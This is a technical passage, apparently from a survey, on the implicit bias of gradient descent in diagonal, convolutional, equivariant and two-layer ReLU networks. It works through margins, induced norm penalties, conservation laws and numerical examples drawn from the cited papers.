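Moroshko and colleagues trained diagonal networks on sets of three points in three dimensions, so they could plot the direction of the predictor on a sphere. They divided the gradient by the loss at each step to reach extremely small losses. In their first data set, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions have the same support vectors. Two-layer networks with $\alpha=100$ and $\alpha=10{,}000$ moved from the average of the data to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor, and then followed the minimisers of $Q_\mu$ to the maximum $\ell_1$-margin predictor. Networks with small initial weights moved more directly towards the $\ell_1$ solution.

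The losses needed were far lower than any real training run reaches. With $\alpha=100$, moving noticeably away from the $\ell_2$ solution took a loss of about $10^{-8700}$, and getting close to the $\ell_1$ solution took a loss of about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. Even with $\alpha=1$, getting close to the $\ell_1$ solution took a loss of about $10^{-434}$, which is too small to represent in standard double-precision arithmetic.

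A second data set has several maximum $\ell_1$-margin predictors, and the initial weights determined which one the network approached. In a third, where the support vectors change during training, the networks left the path of $Q_\mu$ minimisers once $\mu$ fell below about 0.04, even for very large $\alpha$. Three-layer networks with large initial weights also first moved to the $\ell_2$ solution and stayed near that path, but then turned towards the $\ell_{2/3}$ solution. In one of the three-layer experiments, networks with small initial weights converged to a local minimum instead.

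Moroshko and colleagues compared networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers at $\alpha^L=0.1$ and $\alpha^L=1$, using the first data set because its sparse solution is the same at every depth. Deeper networks came closer to this solution at the same loss. The value of $\log(1/\text{loss})$ needed to come within 5% of the smallest $\ell_1$ norm was proportional to $\alpha^L$, as the theory predicts, and this held even at small scales that the theorems do not cover.

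The running example shows the same effect of depth. With $\alpha^L=1$ and a loss of $10^{-100}$, the predictor is $(0.045,0.477)$ with two layers and $(0.018,0.491)$ with three. In general, Moroshko and colleagues estimate that coming within $\delta$ of the $\ell_1$ solution requires $\log(1/\text{loss})$ to be about $\alpha^2e^{1/\delta}$ with two layers, but only $\alpha^L$ times a polynomial in $1/\delta$ with more. The example converges faster than the two-layer estimate because one coordinate of the training point is twice the other, so the predictor's coordinates separate quickly.

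These experiments are tiny, and the formulas are exact only for diagonal networks, but they show that a correct theorem about the limit can fail to describe anything that happens in a feasible run. At moderate scales and losses, Moroshko and colleagues found behaviour that matches neither the kernel predictor nor the sparse one.

### Predictors that conservation laws put out of reach

With small initial weights, gradient descent can reach the sparse predictor at realistic losses, but training can be slow at the start. Jacobs and colleagues show that products of weights create saddle points where at least two weights of the same coordinate are zero. A network with small initial weights starts near such a point, where the gradient is small. In a regression experiment with three layers, 100 features and 300 examples, gradient descent with a small learning rate took much longer to leave this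 region than a method that uses only the signs of the gradients. Moroshko and colleagues cite an earlier result of Shamir that leaving the starting region can take time exponential in the depth.

The conserved quantities can also make some predictors unreachable. If $\kappa_j=0$ in a two-layer network, the two weights of coordinate $j$ always have the same magnitude. For $\beta_j$ to change sign, both would have to reach zero together, and they would then stay there. So $\beta_j$ keeps its initial sign. Suppose that the training point is $(1,-2)$ with label $+1$ and every weight starts at 1. The predictor with margin 1 and the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(0,-0.5)$, but the second coordinate can only shrink towards zero from above. The network instead converges in direction to $(1,0)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm is twice as large. Starting one layer at 1 and the other at 0.9 gives $\kappa_j=0.19$,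 which allows the second coordinate to become negative.

With more layers, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights of the same coordinate. Jacobs and colleagues extend the law to training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. The differences then decay exponentially, so the influence of the initial imbalance fades. Sign-based training instead conserves differences of absolute values. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such laws place extra constraints on the margin in deep diagonal networks that general theorems about homogeneous networks omit.

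*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) replaces the product of two weights in each coordinate with a more general function. This function must be zero at zero weights, and its only critical point must be there, with exactly one direction of steepest increase and one of steepest decrease. For squared loss and infinitesimally small initial weights, the implicit bias of gradient flow is then a modified $\ell_1$ norm. The preference for sparse predictors therefore does not depend on the exact form of the product, although this result is for regression, where the weights stay finite.

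## Linear convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are common in practice, unlike diagonal networks, but a linear convolutional network becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates. A convolutional layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter or kernel, at every position of the input.

### Convolution in Fourier coordinates

In a circular convolution the positions wrap around, so the last input is a neighbour of the first. For an input with $D$ entries and a full-width filter $u$, which has as many weights as the input has entries, the hidden units are

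$$h[d]=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}u[k]\;x[(d+k)\bmod D].$$

The factor $1/\sqrt D$ only simplifies later formulas. Gunasekar and colleagues study networks with $L-1$ such layers followed by a fully connected output layer with weights $v$. These networks can compute every linear predictor.

The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of $D$ waves, where wave $j$ completes $j$ cycles over the $D$ positions. The coefficient of wave $j$ is

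$$\hat\beta[j]=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_m\beta[m]\,e^{-2\pi ijm/D}.$$

With this scaling the transform preserves Euclidean length.

For two layers, collecting the terms that multiply $x[m]$ in the output gives $\beta[m]=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_ku[k]\,v[(m-k)\bmod D]$. In the transform of this sum, the exponential splits into one factor for $u$ and one for $v$, so $\hat\beta[j]=\hat u[j]\,\hat v[j]$. Each further convolutional layer contributes another factor:

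$$\hat\beta=\hat u_1\circ\cdots\circ\hat u_{L-1}\circ\hat v .$$

This is a diagonal network whose coordinates are frequencies instead of input positions.

Since the transform preserves length, the squared norm of the weights equals that of their Fourier coefficients. The argument for diagonal networks then gives the induced penalty

$$R(\beta)=L\sum_j\big|\hat\beta[j]\big|^{2/L}.$$

The penalty $R(\beta)$ depends only on the magnitudes of the complex Fourier coefficients, because one layer can supply the phase (the angle of the complex number). With two layers, the penalty is twice the $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients. As the depth $L$ grows, $R(\beta)/L$ approaches the number of frequencies at which $\beta$ has a nonzero coefficient.

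For the running example $D=2$, and the two waves are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The coefficients of $\beta$ are $(\beta_1+\beta_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\beta_1-\beta_2)/\sqrt2$, and their absolute values add up to $\sqrt2\max(|\beta_1|,|\beta_2|)$. The growing set of predictors is therefore a square, which touches the line $\beta_1+2\beta_2=1$ at a corner:

$$\beta=(1/3,\,1/3).$$

The boundary is 2.12 from the training point, compared with 2.24 for the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor. The output on the new input $(1,-0.7)$ is 0.1, so the two-layer convolutional network labels it positive, while the fully connected network labels it negative. The table gives the convolutional penalty of the fully connected, convolutional and diagonal solutions.

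| Layers | $(0.2,\,0.4)$ | $(1/3,\,1/3)$ | $(0,\,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 8.60 | 16.2 |

The predictor $(0,0.5)$, which a two-layer diagonal network favours, is the most expensive of the three here because it uses both frequencies equally.

### Which predictor gradient descent reaches

For two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to the predictor with the smallest $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ under the margin constraints. The result holds for almost all separable data sets and almost all starting weights, with small enough steps. It assumes that the loss tends to 0, that the weights converge in direction to a separator, that the gradient with respect to $\beta$ converges in direction, and that the phase of every coefficient of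 $\hat\beta$ converges. Directional convergence of the weights guarantees that the phases converge for coefficients that are nonzero in the limiting direction, but not for those that are zero there.

The restriction to almost all starting weights matters. If the filter starts at $(1,-1)$ and the output weights at $(-1,1)$, both layers have a zero coefficient for the wave $(1,1)$, and gradient flow keeps both coefficients at zero. The predictor then keeps the direction $(-1,1)$, whose boundary is only 0.71 from the training point.

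With three or more layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the limit is a first-order stationary point of the problem in $\hat\beta$. This is a weak guarantee, because the stationarity condition places no restriction on frequencies with coefficient zero. With three layers the running example has three stationary points:

- $(1/3,1/3)$, with cost 1.82, is the global minimum.
- $(-1,1)$, with cost 3.78, is a local minimum.
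- $(-13/15,\,14/15)$, with cost 3.91, lies between them and is unstable.

Gradient flow can reach the local minimum from ordinary initial weights. For example, if all three layers start at $(-0.2,0.3)$, the Fourier weights of the wave $(1,-1)$ are initially five times as large in magnitude as those of $(1,1)$. The weights of $(1,-1)$ then grow to infinity in magnitude, while those of $(1,1)$ never exceed 0.18. The predictor converges in direction to $(-1,1)$, which labels the new input negative.

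The initial scale has the same effect as in diagonal networks. If a two-layer network starts with the filter $(1,0)$ and zero output weights, its predictor first follows the direction $(0.2,0.4)$, and the predicted label of the new input becomes positive when the training score passes 2.6. If the filter starts at $(10,0)$, the label does not change until the score reaches 260, when the loss is about $10^{-113}$.

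### Kernel size

Filters used in practice are much narrower than the input. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) works out the induced penalty of two-layer networks for every kernel size $K$ from 1 to $D$.

To see how $K$ enters, hold the filter $u$ fixed. The output layer must then have $\hat v[j]=\hat\beta[j]/\hat u[j]$, which costs

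$$\lVert v\rVert^2=\sum_j\frac{|\hat\beta[j]|^2}{|\hat u[j]|^2}.$$

This is the penalty of the linear model with rescaled coordinates, where the coordinates are frequencies and frequency $j$ has scale $|\hat u[j]|$. Training the filter sets these scales, and the kernel size restricts which scales are possible.

A filter with one weight gives every frequency the same scale, so the penalty is $2\sqrt D\,\lVert\beta\rVert$, the $\ell_2$ penalty. A full-width filter can set the scales freely, which leads to $2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$. With two weights and norm 1, the squared scales are $(1+\alpha\cos(2\pi j/D))/D$, where $\alpha$ is twice the product of the weights. Neighbouring frequencies then have similar scales, and the penalty is

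$$R(\beta)=2\sqrt D\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_j\frac{|\hat\beta[j]|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi j/D)}} .$$

Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt that larger kernels have simple formulas, but they prove that the penalty is always a norm, which a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem) can compute. They also prove the bounds

$$2\sqrt{D/K}\,\lVert\beta\rVert\le R(\beta)\le2\sqrt D\,\lVert\beta\rVert,\qquad 2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1\le R(\beta)\le2\sqrt{\lceil D/K\rceil}\,\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1 .$$

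With three weights, for instance, the penalty stays within a factor of $\sqrt3$ of the $\ell_2$ penalty, however long the input is.

The effect is easiest to see with a single training point $x$ labelled $+1$. With kernel size 1, the minimiser is a multiple of $x$. With kernel size 2, it is a multiple of

$$x[d]\pm\tfrac12\big(x[d-1]+x[d+1]\big),$$

with the plus sign if $\sum_dx[d]\,x[d+1]$ is positive. The predictor is then a blurred copy of the training point, and with the minus sign it is a sharpened one. With full width, the minimiser is generally a pure wave at the frequency where $x$ has its largest coefficient. In the running example kernel size 2 is already full width, so enlarging the kernel from 1 to 2 moves the solution from $(0.2,0.4)$ to $(1/3,1/3)$ and changes the new input's label.

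### The number of channels

Convolutional layers usually apply many filters in parallel, and the output of each is called a channel. With $C$ channels, $\hat\beta[j]=\sum_c\hat u_c[j]\,\hat v_c[j]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the smallest value of $\sum_c|\hat v_c[j]|^2$ that produces a given $\hat\beta[j]$ is $|\hat\beta[j]|^2/\sum_c|\hat u_c[j]|^2$. With the output weights chosen this way, the squared norm of all the network's weights therefore depends on the filters only through the sums $\sum_c|\hat u_c[j]|^2$.

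Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a single filter can always produce the same sums as several filters of the same size. For example, the filters $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ together have the same sums and the same squared norm, 3, as the single filter $(1.618,\,0.618)$. At full width the single filter is easy to construct, since its Fourier magnitudes can be any symmetric set of numbers. For narrower kernels, they write the filters as polynomials and build the single filter from the roots of the combined polynomial.

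When the input has one channel, such as a greyscale image, extra output channels never reduce the weight norm needed to represent a predictor. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that earlier work had established this only when the number of output channels exceeded a threshold that could be as large as the data set.

Inputs with $R$ channels, such as the three colours of an image, are different. The predictor is now a matrix with one column per input channel, and some predictors are out of reach unless $KC\ge\min(R,D)$. With kernel size 1 and enough output channels, the penalty is $2\sqrt D$ times the nuclear norm, as a two-layer fully connected network with several outputs would suggest. At full width it is

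$$2\sum_j\sqrt{\sum_r|\hat\beta_r[j]|^2},$$

which favours few frequencies but does not favour using few colours at each frequency. For general kernels the penalty stops depending on $C$ once $C\ge RK$, and Jagadeesan and colleagues conjecture that $C\ge R$ is enough.

### Experiments on images

To test whether gradient descent follows these formulas, Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in 128 images from the MNIST data set. They initialized the linear networks with weights of scale about 0.001, trained the networks to a loss of $10^{-6}$, and rescaled the weights to make the lowest score 1. The table gives the resulting squared weight norms.

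| Kernel | Linear network | ReLU network with biases |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times1$ | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| $3\times3$ | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| $8\times8$ | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| $16\times16$ | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| $28\times28$ | 2.7–2.8 | 3.4–3.5 |

Networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 channels gave nearly the same values. The agreement for ReLU networks goes beyond the theory, which covers only linear networks. The ReLU figures are medians of five runs, which hide occasional failures. For a ReLU network without biases and with $1\times1$ kernels, four runs ended at 11.4 and one at 109.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues suspect that the outlying run converged to a stationary point that is not a minimum.

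Training had also not reached the limit. The smallest possible penalties for the linear networks are 9.32 with $1\times1$ kernels and 2.10 with $28\times28$ kernels. (The paper swaps these two figures, which must be an error because a larger kernel never raises the penalty.) The trained networks were about 10% and 30% above these values, respectively. Even so, the predictors had the expected form, using many frequencies with $1\times1$ kernels and only a few with $28\times28$ kernels.

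On colour images of cars and dogs from CIFAR-10, linear networks with $3\times3$ kernels had a squared norm of 215 with one channel and 183 with two, three, four or eight. The theory predicts that the norm stops changing by three channels at the latest.

Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, find a related penalty in deep ReLU convolutional networks. The smallest squared weight norm needed to compute a function grows in proportion to depth. They conjecture that, without pooling (averaging neighbouring units), the growth per layer equals the number of frequencies, counted over all channels, that the middle layers must keep. They prove that the growth is no larger by constructing a network whose first layers compress the input into those frequencies, whose middle layers pass them on unchanged, and whose last layers compute the output. They have a matching lower bound only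 in some cases, including certain linear functions. They analyse training with an explicit penalty on the weights, so their results do not establish that gradient descent alone finds such networks.

### A counterexample from shared weights

For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, a KKT point is a global optimum in parameter space if every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights. Vardi and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when units share weights. Their network splits a four-dimensional input into two patches, applies the same filter $w$ to both, and combines the results with output weights $v$:

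$$f(x)=v_1\,w\cdot(x_1,x_2)+v_2\,w\cdot(x_3,x_4).$$

The only training point is $x=(4,\,0.71,\,-4,\,0.71)$ with label $+1$, where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt2$. Training starts at $w=(0,1)$ and $v=(0.71,0.71)$. The filter gives zero weight to the entries $4$ and $-4$, and their contributions to the gradient cancel because the output weights are equal. Gradient flow therefore lengthens both vectors without turning them, so it converges in direction to the starting weights, which have squared norm 2 and give the training point a score of 1.

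These weights are not a local optimum. For small $\varepsilon>0$, take

$$w'=(\sqrt\varepsilon,\;1-\varepsilon),\qquad v'=\Big(\tfrac1{\sqrt2}+\tfrac{\sqrt\varepsilon}2,\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{\sqrt\varepsilon}2\Big).$$

The score rises to $1+3\varepsilon$, while the squared norm falls to $2-\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon^2$. The global optimum uses only the large entries, with $\beta=(0.125,0,-0.125,0)$ and a squared norm of 0.35. Both hidden units are nonzero throughout, so assuming nonzero hidden units, which is enough for networks without weight sharing, is not enough here.

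A change of coordinates explains the failure. Let $p_1,p_2$ be the entries of $w$, and let $r_1=(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $r_2=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$. On the training point the output is $5.66\,p_1r_1+p_2r_2$, which is the output of a two-layer diagonal network that starts with $p_1=r_1=0$. This is the same flat spot where the diagonal network got stuck, but weight sharing makes it harder to see because neither hidden unit has zero weights.

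In this example, a small disturbance is enough to escape the flat spot. If $p_1$ and $r_1$ start at 0.01 instead of 0, the large entries account for half of the score by the time the loss reaches about $5\times10^{-5}$.

### Networks built for other symmetries

A circular convolution treats all shifts of the input alike. Other networks do the same for rotations, reflections or permutations by convolving over the relevant group, a set of reversible operations that contains every combination of its members. Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, analyse linear versions of these networks with full-width filters and a fully connected last layer.

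If the order of the operations doesn't matter, as with shifts, the penalty is again the $\ell_{2/L}$ one on Fourier coefficients. If it does matter, as when one rotates and reflects a square, some coefficients of the group's Fourier transform are matrices. Convolution multiplies these matrices, so the penalty acts on their singular values, as in fully connected networks with several outputs. With $\sigma_{\rho,i}$ the singular values of coefficient $\rho$, a matrix of size $d_\rho\times d_\rho$, the network is biased towards a small value of

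$$\sum_\rho d_\rho\sum_i\sigma_{\rho,i}^{2/L}.$$

Lawrence and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point of this penalty under the margin constraints. For non-commutative groups, they assume that the loss tends to 0 and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. In their experiments with three-layer networks, including one on the MNIST digits 1 and 5, the group-convolutional network ended with a smaller penalty than an ordinary convolutional or fully connected network. They found the same pattern in ReLU networks after replacing each network with its linear approximation around each data point.

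A predictor that uses few frequencies must use many input entries. The solution $(1/3,1/3)$ has one nonzero frequency and two nonzero entries, while $(0,0.5)$ has two nonzero frequencies and one nonzero entry. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that whether the bias helps on new data depends on whether the true predictor is sparse in its frequencies or in its input entries.

Their networks are not invariant, so applying one of the group's operations to the input can change the output. Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, note that the only invariant linear predictors in this setting are multiples of the sum of the inputs. In the running example, a shift swaps the two entries, so an invariant predictor must have $\beta_1=\beta_2$. For the training point $(1,-2)$ with label $+1$, the two-layer convolutional network is biased toward $(1/3,-1/3)$,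 while the smallest invariant predictor with margin 1 is $(-1,-1)$.

Chen and Zhu study networks that are invariant by construction, and they let the group act on the inputs in a less restrictive way. They assume that the group operations preserve Euclidean length, that the form of the first layer lets the network compute every invariant linear predictor, and that gradient flow on the exponential loss brings the total loss below 1. Under these assumptions, the predictor converges to the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin among all invariant predictors, whatever the depth. A fully connected linear network converges to the same predictor if its training data include every transformed copy of each example (data augmentation).

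If the symmetry swaps the two coordinates, the augmented data are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and both methods give $(1/3,1/3)$, whose boundary is 2.12 from each point. The fully connected solution for the original point alone is $(0.2,0.4)$, whose boundary is 2.24 from $(1,2)$ but only 1.79 from $(2,1)$. Chen and Zhu prove that the invariant network's margin on the augmented data is always at least as large as the fully connected network's.

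The equivalence with data augmentation fails when the operations change lengths. Chen and Zhu use the same training point $(1,2)$ with the operation that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_1,\,2x_1+x_2)$, so the transformed copy is $(-1,4)$. The invariant network converges to the direction of $(1/3,1/3)$, which gives both points a score of 1. The fully connected network trained on both points converges to the direction of $(0.2,0.4)$, which gives them scores of 1 and 1.4, so it is not invariant.

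## Two-layer ReLU networks

All the networks so far compute linear predictors, so one vector $\beta$ describes the function each has learned. A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

where hidden unit, or neuron, $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$. A neuron is active on an input if $w_j\cdot x>0$. Its output is zero on one side of the line $w_j\cdot x=0$ and rises on the other, so the sum is a function with several bends.

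For a linear predictor, the score divided by $\lVert\beta\rVert$ is the distance to the decision boundary, which gives "the maximum-margin predictor" a default meaning. For a nonlinear function, no fixed ratio links score and distance, and distance alone does not single out a function. The boundary must cross the segment between any two training points with opposite labels, so its distance to the nearest training point is at most half the smallest distance between the classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, achieves this maximum on every data set, and so do many other classifiers. Dividing the smallest score by the largest value of $|f|$ doesn't single out a function either, because any function that equals the label at every training point and stays between $-1$ and $1$ elsewhere has the largest possible margin.

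The phrase therefore needs a norm on functions, and the induced penalty supplies one.

### The cost of a neuron

The squared norm of the weights is a sum over neurons. As with the single neuron at the start, rescaling can lower each neuron's share to $2|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$, reached when the neuron is balanced, meaning that $|v_j|=\lVert w_j\rVert$. The induced penalty is therefore

$$R(f)=2\min\sum_j|v_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert ,$$

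where the minimum is over all networks that compute $f$. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, call the sum the path norm. Gradient flow approaches balance by itself. Vardi and colleagues prove that it conserves $\lVert w_j\rVert^2-v_j^2$ for each neuron, so this difference becomes negligible relative to the growing weights.

If every $w_j$ has length 1, the sum is $\sum_j|v_j|$. A two-layer ReLU network thus resembles a two-layer diagonal network with one coordinate for every possible neuron direction, and its $\ell_1$ penalty favours using few directions.

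For the single training point $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, the score is at most $\sqrt5\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$, with equality only if every contributing neuron has a weight vector along $(1,2)$ and a positive output weight. The function with score 1 that needs the smallest squared weight norm is therefore $\max(0,\,0.2x_1+0.4x_2)$. That norm is 0.89, the same as for the best two-layer linear network. On the new input $(1,-0.7)$ the function outputs exactly 0, so it assigns no label. A ReLU network can also compute the linear predictor $\beta=(0.2,0.4)$, because $\beta\cdot x=\max(0,\beta\cdot x)-\max(0,-\beta\cdot x)$, but the second neuron doubles the squared norm to 1.79.

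The KKT conditions contain a test for whether a network is the cheapest. With the multipliers $\lambda_i$, define for every unit vector $\theta$

$$G(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\max(0,\,\theta\cdot x_i).$$

At a balanced KKT point, $|G|=1$ in the direction of every neuron with nonzero weights. If also $|G(\theta)|\le1$ in all other directions, no network of any width satisfies the constraints with a smaller norm. To see this, take any other network whose scores $q_i$ are all at least 1. Then

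$$\sum_i\lambda_i\le\sum_i\lambda_iq_i=\sum_jv_j\lVert w_j\rVert\,G(\theta_j)\le\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the direction of $w_j$, and the KKT point attains $\sum_i\lambda_i$. The bound on unused directions plays the same role as $|h_j|\le1$ in diagonal networks, and here too the KKT conditions in weight space do not include it.

### The norm of a function

With no limit on width, the penalty has a description that does not mention weights. Savarese and colleagues (2019) found it for functions of one variable. Their networks have biases, which shift each neuron's bend away from the origin and do not count towards the weight norm. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, restate the formula for half the squared weight norm:

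$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

A neuron changes the slope of $f$ by $|v_j|\,|w_j|$ at its bend, so the integral is the sum of these changes. The second term covers functions such as $f(x)=x$, which has no bends but still takes two neurons to represent. A triangular bump of height 1 that is zero outside the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ has slope changes of $1/\varepsilon$, $2/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Its norm is $4/\varepsilon$, so narrower spikes have larger norms.

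With $d$ inputs, a neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and the cost adds up the bending over all hyperplanes. For sufficiently smooth $f$ that die away at infinity, Ongie and colleagues prove that it is

$$\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal R}=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\,\big\lVert\,\mathcal R\{(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}f\}\,\big\rVert_1 .$$

The Laplacian $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives, and the Radon transform $\mathcal R$ integrates a function over every hyperplane. Up to a constant, the transformed function's value at a hyperplane is the total output weight of the neurons that bend there. Duality extends the definition to other functions. The formula gives the exact minimum norm if the network also has a linear term that does not count towards the norm. Without that term, the minimum norm is at most $2\lVert\nabla f(\infty)\rVert$ higher, where $\nabla f(\infty)$ is the average gradient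 far from the origin. The function $|x_1|+x_2$ reaches this limit.

Shrinking a function horizontally by a factor $\varepsilon$ multiplies $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal R}$ by $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the input dimension. In three dimensions, the smooth bump equal to $(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)^2$ on the unit ball and 0 outside it has norm 46.3, and the same bump shrunk to a ball of radius 0.1 has norm 463. Ongie and colleagues point out that without such growth, the fit with the smallest norm would be a spike on each data point.

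The smoothness needed for a finite penalty also increases with the input dimension $d$. Functions whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ are integrable have a finite penalty. But with two or more inputs, almost every continuous piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has an infinite penalty. Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that a three-layer ReLU network can compute with small weights, but that two-layer networks with bounded weights cannot approximate at any width. They also prove that no kernel method has this penalty as its norm.

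### Very wide networks

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network converges to a predictor with the largest margin in a norm of this kind, but with the biases included. This limit is a global optimum even though training is non-convex.

This follows from how the neurons grow. With $\lambda_i=e^{-q_i}$ in the definition of $G$, the chain rule shows that the logarithm of $|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$ grows at rate $2G(\theta_j)$ for a balanced neuron with a positive output weight, while its direction $\theta_j$ moves uphill on $G$. For a negative output weight, the rate is $-2G(\theta_j)$ and the direction moves downhill. Neurons at the highest peaks of $|G|$ eventually outgrow all the others, so the neurons that matter in the limit have the largest $|G|$ of any direction, which is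 the missing optimality condition. It holds only if some neurons start where they can reach the highest peak, and an infinitely wide network can start with neurons in every direction.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The initial neurons cover all directions, as Gaussian weights do.
- The loss has an exponential tail, and the network can fit any labels on the training inputs. For ReLU networks with biases, distinct inputs are enough.
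- A neuron's output is a differentiable function of its weights, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly. This excludes plain ReLU units but allows squared ones.
- The distribution of neuron directions, weighted by squared size, converges during training, and so do the relative weights of the examples in the gradient.

Chizat and Bach consider the last assumption reasonable but could not prove it. The theorem also gives no convergence rate and no bound on how wide the network must be. For finite networks, it implies only that the margin approaches the maximum as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order. A network whose neurons all start in one direction generally does not reach the maximum margin.

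If only the output layer is trained, the directions $\theta_j$ stay at their random initial values, and the model is logistic regression on fixed features. Gradient descent then minimises $\sum_jv_j^2$ instead of $\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$, which spreads the output over many neurons. As the width grows, the result approaches a kernel support vector machine, the maximum-margin predictor in a norm defined by a kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs). For the training point $(1,2)$ and neurons without biases, this predictor gives the new input $(1,-0.7)$ an output of 0.14 and a positive label. The two-layer linear network gave $-0.08$, and the ReLU network that minimises $\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$ gives 0.

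Chizat and Bach do give convergence rates for two simpler procedures. If only the output layer is trained, the margin is within order $1/\sqrt t$ of its limit after $t$ steps. If the neurons keep their initial directions and only their sizes change, the gap is of order $\log t/\sqrt t$. However, covering the directions well enough can take a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension.

The theorem does not cover plain ReLU neurons, but experiments tested 1,000 of them on two-dimensional inputs. Training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. A network with very large initial weights (standard deviation 40) first approached the maximum-margin predictor of the kernel regime and then the one for the network's own norm, much as diagonal networks do. The second predictor can have better test-error guarantees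 than a kernel method.

### Two neurons, one of them idle

Even with only two neurons and ordinary random initial weights, gradient flow can miss the largest margin. Vardi and colleagues give an example with training inputs $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Gradient flow can miss the largest margin here when the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight and the second starts inactive on both.

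The second neuron has no effect on either score, so its gradient is zero and it never moves. The first neuron has to handle both inputs. If it leans towards one of them, the other has the lower score and the larger gradient, which pulls the neuron back. The horizontal part of $w_1$ therefore stays between 0 and its initial value, while the vertical part grows without bound. Rescaled to a smallest score of 1, the limit is

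$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0,$$

with squared norm 8.

Using one neuron per input gives a much smaller norm. Each neuron points at its own input and gives it a score of 1. The inputs are 152 degrees apart, so each neuron is inactive on the other's input. The squared norm is $16/\sqrt{17}\approx3.88$. No network of any width can give both inputs a score of at least 1 with a smaller norm, because a neuron with $|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert=1$ adds at most 1.03 to the sum of the two scores if it is active on one input, and at most 0.5 if it is active on both.

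The trained network matches the maximum $\ell_2$-margin linear predictor on the training data. The constraints $\beta_1+\beta_2/4\ge1$ and $-\beta_1+\beta_2/4\ge1$ force $\beta_2\ge4$, so this predictor is $(0,4)$. The network computes $\max(0,4x_2)$, which equals $4x_2$ on both inputs. Its linear margin is therefore at its maximum, but its parameter-space margin is 0.125, while the maximum is 0.258.

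The trained network is not even a local optimum. For small $\varepsilon>0$, take

$$w_1'=\big(\tfrac\varepsilon2,\,2-2\varepsilon\big),\quad v_1'=2,\quad w_2'=\big(-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\,0\big),\quad v_2'=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Both scores are still exactly 1, and the squared norm is $8-4\varepsilon+4.25\,\varepsilon^2$, which is 7.64 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The first neuron has turned slightly towards $(1,\tfrac14)$, and the second makes up for the score lost on the other input. The multipliers at the trained network are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=2$, so $G$ is 2.06 in the direction of either input, more than twice the bound in the optimality condition.

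This is the same kind of flat spot as in the diagonal network that started at $(1,0)$, since both weights of a neuron are zero in the limit. But the diagonal network needed some weights to be exactly zero at the start, whereas here the second neuron can start with weights of any size. Its weights become negligible only because the first neuron's weights grow. The second neuron then stays idle however long training lasts.

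The trap therefore has positive probability. The active neuron's $w_j$ must lie within 14 degrees of straight up, and the idle neuron's within 14 degrees of straight down. If all directions and both signs of the output weights are equally likely, the conditions hold in about 0.6% of random starts. The chance that every neuron starts out active on both inputs or on neither falls from about 2.4% with two neurons to about $10^{-8}$ with ten.

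The idle neuron also affects predictions. On the input $(1,-0.7)$, the first neuron is inactive throughout training and the second is active, so the output has the same sign as $v_2$, which was initialized randomly and never changed. The minimum-norm network outputs 0.78 on this input.

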